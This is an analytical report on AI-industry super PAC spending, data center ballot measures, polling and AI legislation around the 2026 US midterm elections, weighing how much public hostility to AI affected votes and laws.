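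It was modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that such a group raises a huge fund, uses it against candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and gives money to allies in both parties. Much of its power comes from fear, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose after an expensive campaign may drop a bill without the group spending anything more.

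Several other groups spent money on AI politics, and some opposed Leading the Future. The table draws on Stan, Sledge, Transformer, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Group | Known supporters | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light regulation, one national rulebook |
| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Stronger safeguards |
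| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire | Focused on AI regulation |
| Guardrails Alliance | Calls itself a group of workers and activists | Stronger regulation |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Not reported | Conservative; one of its ads promoted AI and warned against left-wing regulation |
| Innovation Council Action | Endorsed by David Sacks, a Trump adviser | Pro-innovation; planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans |

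Amodei gave Public First $1 million, so people from OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposite sides in these elections. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections.

The source of the money is not always clear. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes Sledge's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

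### The New York primary

The most expensive fight over AI was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which is 42 percent of what the two networks spent on primaries.

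Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had defeated its target and could hope that other legislators would notice. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose an ally of the industry. Bores told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The side that spent more lost, which counts against the view that money decides elections.

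### AI money in November

After the primaries, the AI groups became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy. A group that supports near-certain winners can claim a high success rate and may earn some loyalty. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

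The groups did badly in most of the competitive races they entered. These are some of the main ones:

| Race | AI group's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
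| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |

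(White puts the AI spending for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, a little less than Stan does.)

In South Carolina, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The results alone don't show that the industry's money hurt the candidates it supported, because Democrats won control of Congress that night and Republicans lost all over the country. Most Republicans supported by either side of the AI fight lost, including some whom Public First had helped. To show that the money hurt them, someone would have to compare these candidates with similar Republicans who got no AI money.

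Some reports also overstate the industry's defeat by combining AI and cryptocurrency spending. White's figure of $250 million covers both. AI super PACs spent $79 million of it across 68 House and Senate seats, and the largest loss, more than $64 million in the Ohio Senate race, was crypto money.

### Local votes on data centers

The industry's clearest defeats were in local ballot measures. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47 measures in ten states on November 3. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them and 73 percent of the roughly 260,000 votes. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) gives 40 wins out of 41. Lundry's total may be higher because it includes measures that never mention data centers.

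In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on the decision. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but about 80 percent of voters still voted to overturn the rezoning.

People were most hostile when asked about a specific project. The restrictive side averaged 79 percent in votes on particular projects, but 51 percent in votes on procedures, such as adopting township zoning. It lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters found a similar pattern. They split evenly on data centers nationally, at 40 percent each, but 65 percent opposed one in their own town.

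These votes changed policies, but the 260,000 ballots were well under 1 percent of those cast nationwide, and many of the measures were in places where opponents were already organized. The results show that people who get to vote on a data center usually reject it, but they don't show that most Americans would vote for or against a member of Congress because of AI.

### Did AI move votes?

The answers to that question depend heavily on the wording. The table includes two versions of a question from a TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters shortly before the election. OpenAI paid for the survey. The NBC, AP and TrueDot results come from Lundry, and the Cygnal result comes from Mills.

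| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers as a factor in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers as a crucial factor | About 1 in 4 |
| TrueDot, asked directly | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, asked first whether they had any influence | Same | 33% |
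| TrueDot | Data centers as the most important issue | 3% |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm | AI as what drove the vote | 1% |

TrueDot randomly assigned voters to one of two versions of its question, so the 24-point difference is almost certainly due to the wording. People asked how much something mattered may feel that "some" is the polite answer. Many say it did not matter at all when the first question offers that answer. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low number, but it would be hard to produce this difference by choosing a friendly sample, because both groups came from the same sample.

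The high figures also look less impressive next to those for other issues. In the NBC exit poll, 90 percent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, and 74 percent the war in Iran. The AP survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), but a large sample doesn't show what respondents mean by "crucial".

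These questions don't measure how people would have voted if data centers had not been an issue. A lifelong Democrat who hates data centers can truthfully call them a major factor and still vote as they always have. CBS News (2026) similarly found that most Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

There is also some evidence that the hostility affected the midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) both credit anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points, though the poll was for Climate Power, an advocacy group.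 *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters preferred Democrats on nearly every issue, so a lead on data centers was not unusual.

Ohio is probably the best case for an effect. Sherrod Brown ran ads there calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and a Republican campaign memo reportedly called the issue an anchor around Husted's neck. Brown won by about five points. Data centers alone could account for that margin only if they switched about 2.5 percent of voters from Husted to Brown. That is possible, but Brown was also a former senator running in a very good year for Democrats.

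However, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concedes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the ads no longer distinguished the candidates. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the subject. It is also possible that the ads simply did not work very well.

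Data centers may have mattered most as a cost-of-living issue. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers, at 23 percent, followed by "AI harms" at 15 percent. Lundry argues that voters can't reject grocery prices but can reject a building they expect to raise their power bill. If so, a vote against a data center is often a complaint about prices and only partly a judgment of AI.

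### How the parties took up the issue

Politicians treated the issue as important. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads mentioning data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported a ban or moratorium.

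Some candidates changed their minds during the campaign. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley first opposed any moratorium, then supported one after his Republican opponent pressured him. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, but lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt new approvals. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also became more skeptical and won. A politician who expects nearly every voter to agree with a position has little to lose by taking it, even if few will base their vote on it.

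Opposition to data centers crosses party lines. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said in Newsweek's webinar that the places restricting data centers showed little difference between Democrats and Republicans.

Republicans are more divided about AI itself. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27 percent wanted a pause. Only 29 percent would support a data center within ten miles of their home. A supporter can therefore back Trump's position on AI and still object to having the data centers it requires nearby.

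Republican critics of the industry have different complaints. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, opposes the White House's plan to override state AI laws because she thinks states must keep the power to pass them. Senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said guardrails were needed, according to Axios. A columnist at the conservative site PJ Media wants AI to advance much more slowly because of what it could do to human skills and effort.

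Democrats are also divided. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called on the party to refuse donations from the AI industry, while Senator Maria Cantwell was open to negotiating over the White House's framework. After Coxon resigned, Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for a bipartisan AI kill switch.

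### Bills to pause or ban AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would ban data center construction nationwide until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains, and stop it from raising utility prices. Transformer criticized the bill for not defining "safe" or "effective", which would make it unclear when the ban should end. The bill would also restrict exports to stop AI development from moving to countries with weaker rules, but it has no plan for an international treaty. Transformer gave it virtually no chance of becoming law and treated it as a way to send a message.

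In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The main objection, made in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), is that the definitions are too broad. In November, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

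The moratorium bill is meant to turn opposition to data centers into action on jobs, utility bills and safety. The superintelligence ban is mainly about losing control of AI, which fewer voters seem to have had in mind when they complained about data centers. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so either idea could get a more serious hearing. But Trump, the industry's most prominent defender, could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.

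### Which laws did public hostility help pass?

The local ballot measures are the clearest example of public hostility affecting the law, because voters decided them directly. The state and local data center moratoriums that legislators introduced in 2026 are nearly as clear, since opposition was high and rising at the time. These measures restrict data centers but don't regulate what AI models may do.

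The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act were concerned about catastrophic risks from advanced models, and the dispute over local data centers had little to do with the act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, four months before Barnes's article. Because it takes effect on January 1, 2027, it could be mistaken for a response to the anger of 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

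Still, concern about AI had been high since 2023, which may have made it easier for New York legislators to vote for the act. The industry also had influence. The version that passed the legislature allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and Hochul agreed to sign only after negotiating changes that cut the maximum to $1 million. California's SB 53, a similar law, also predates the article. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025.

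Illinois's audit law is mixed evidence that public hostility has changed laws. It grew out of a bill that legislators were already considering in April, but the unpopularity of the rival liability shield probably helped it pass.

### Other pressures on politicians

The strongest argument against Barnes's prediction is that AI remains a low priority for voters, as earlier polls also found. When TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 10 percent chose data centers, compared with 27 percent for grocery costs and 38 percent for the economy.

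Politicians also have local economic reasons to support the industry. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the Newsweek webinar that some parts of the country want the development and that a national ban would be a bad idea. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warns that communities that refuse projects will lose tax revenue. These arguments may persuade officials setting a budget more than they persuaded voters, especially in states that already depend on the income.

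Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, found that voters who hardly considered AI when choosing a candidate still named AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries Democrats should crack down on. He also heard people in focus groups describe data centers as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Telling them that data centers run GPS and Netflix did little to persuade them, because those services already worked fine.

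That combination lets politicians regulate without much fear of voters, but it also lets them settle for less than they promised. Crowley campaigned on a moratorium, but two days after the election he was discussing rules that would make developers disclose their water and energy use, win community support and protect other customers from energy costs.
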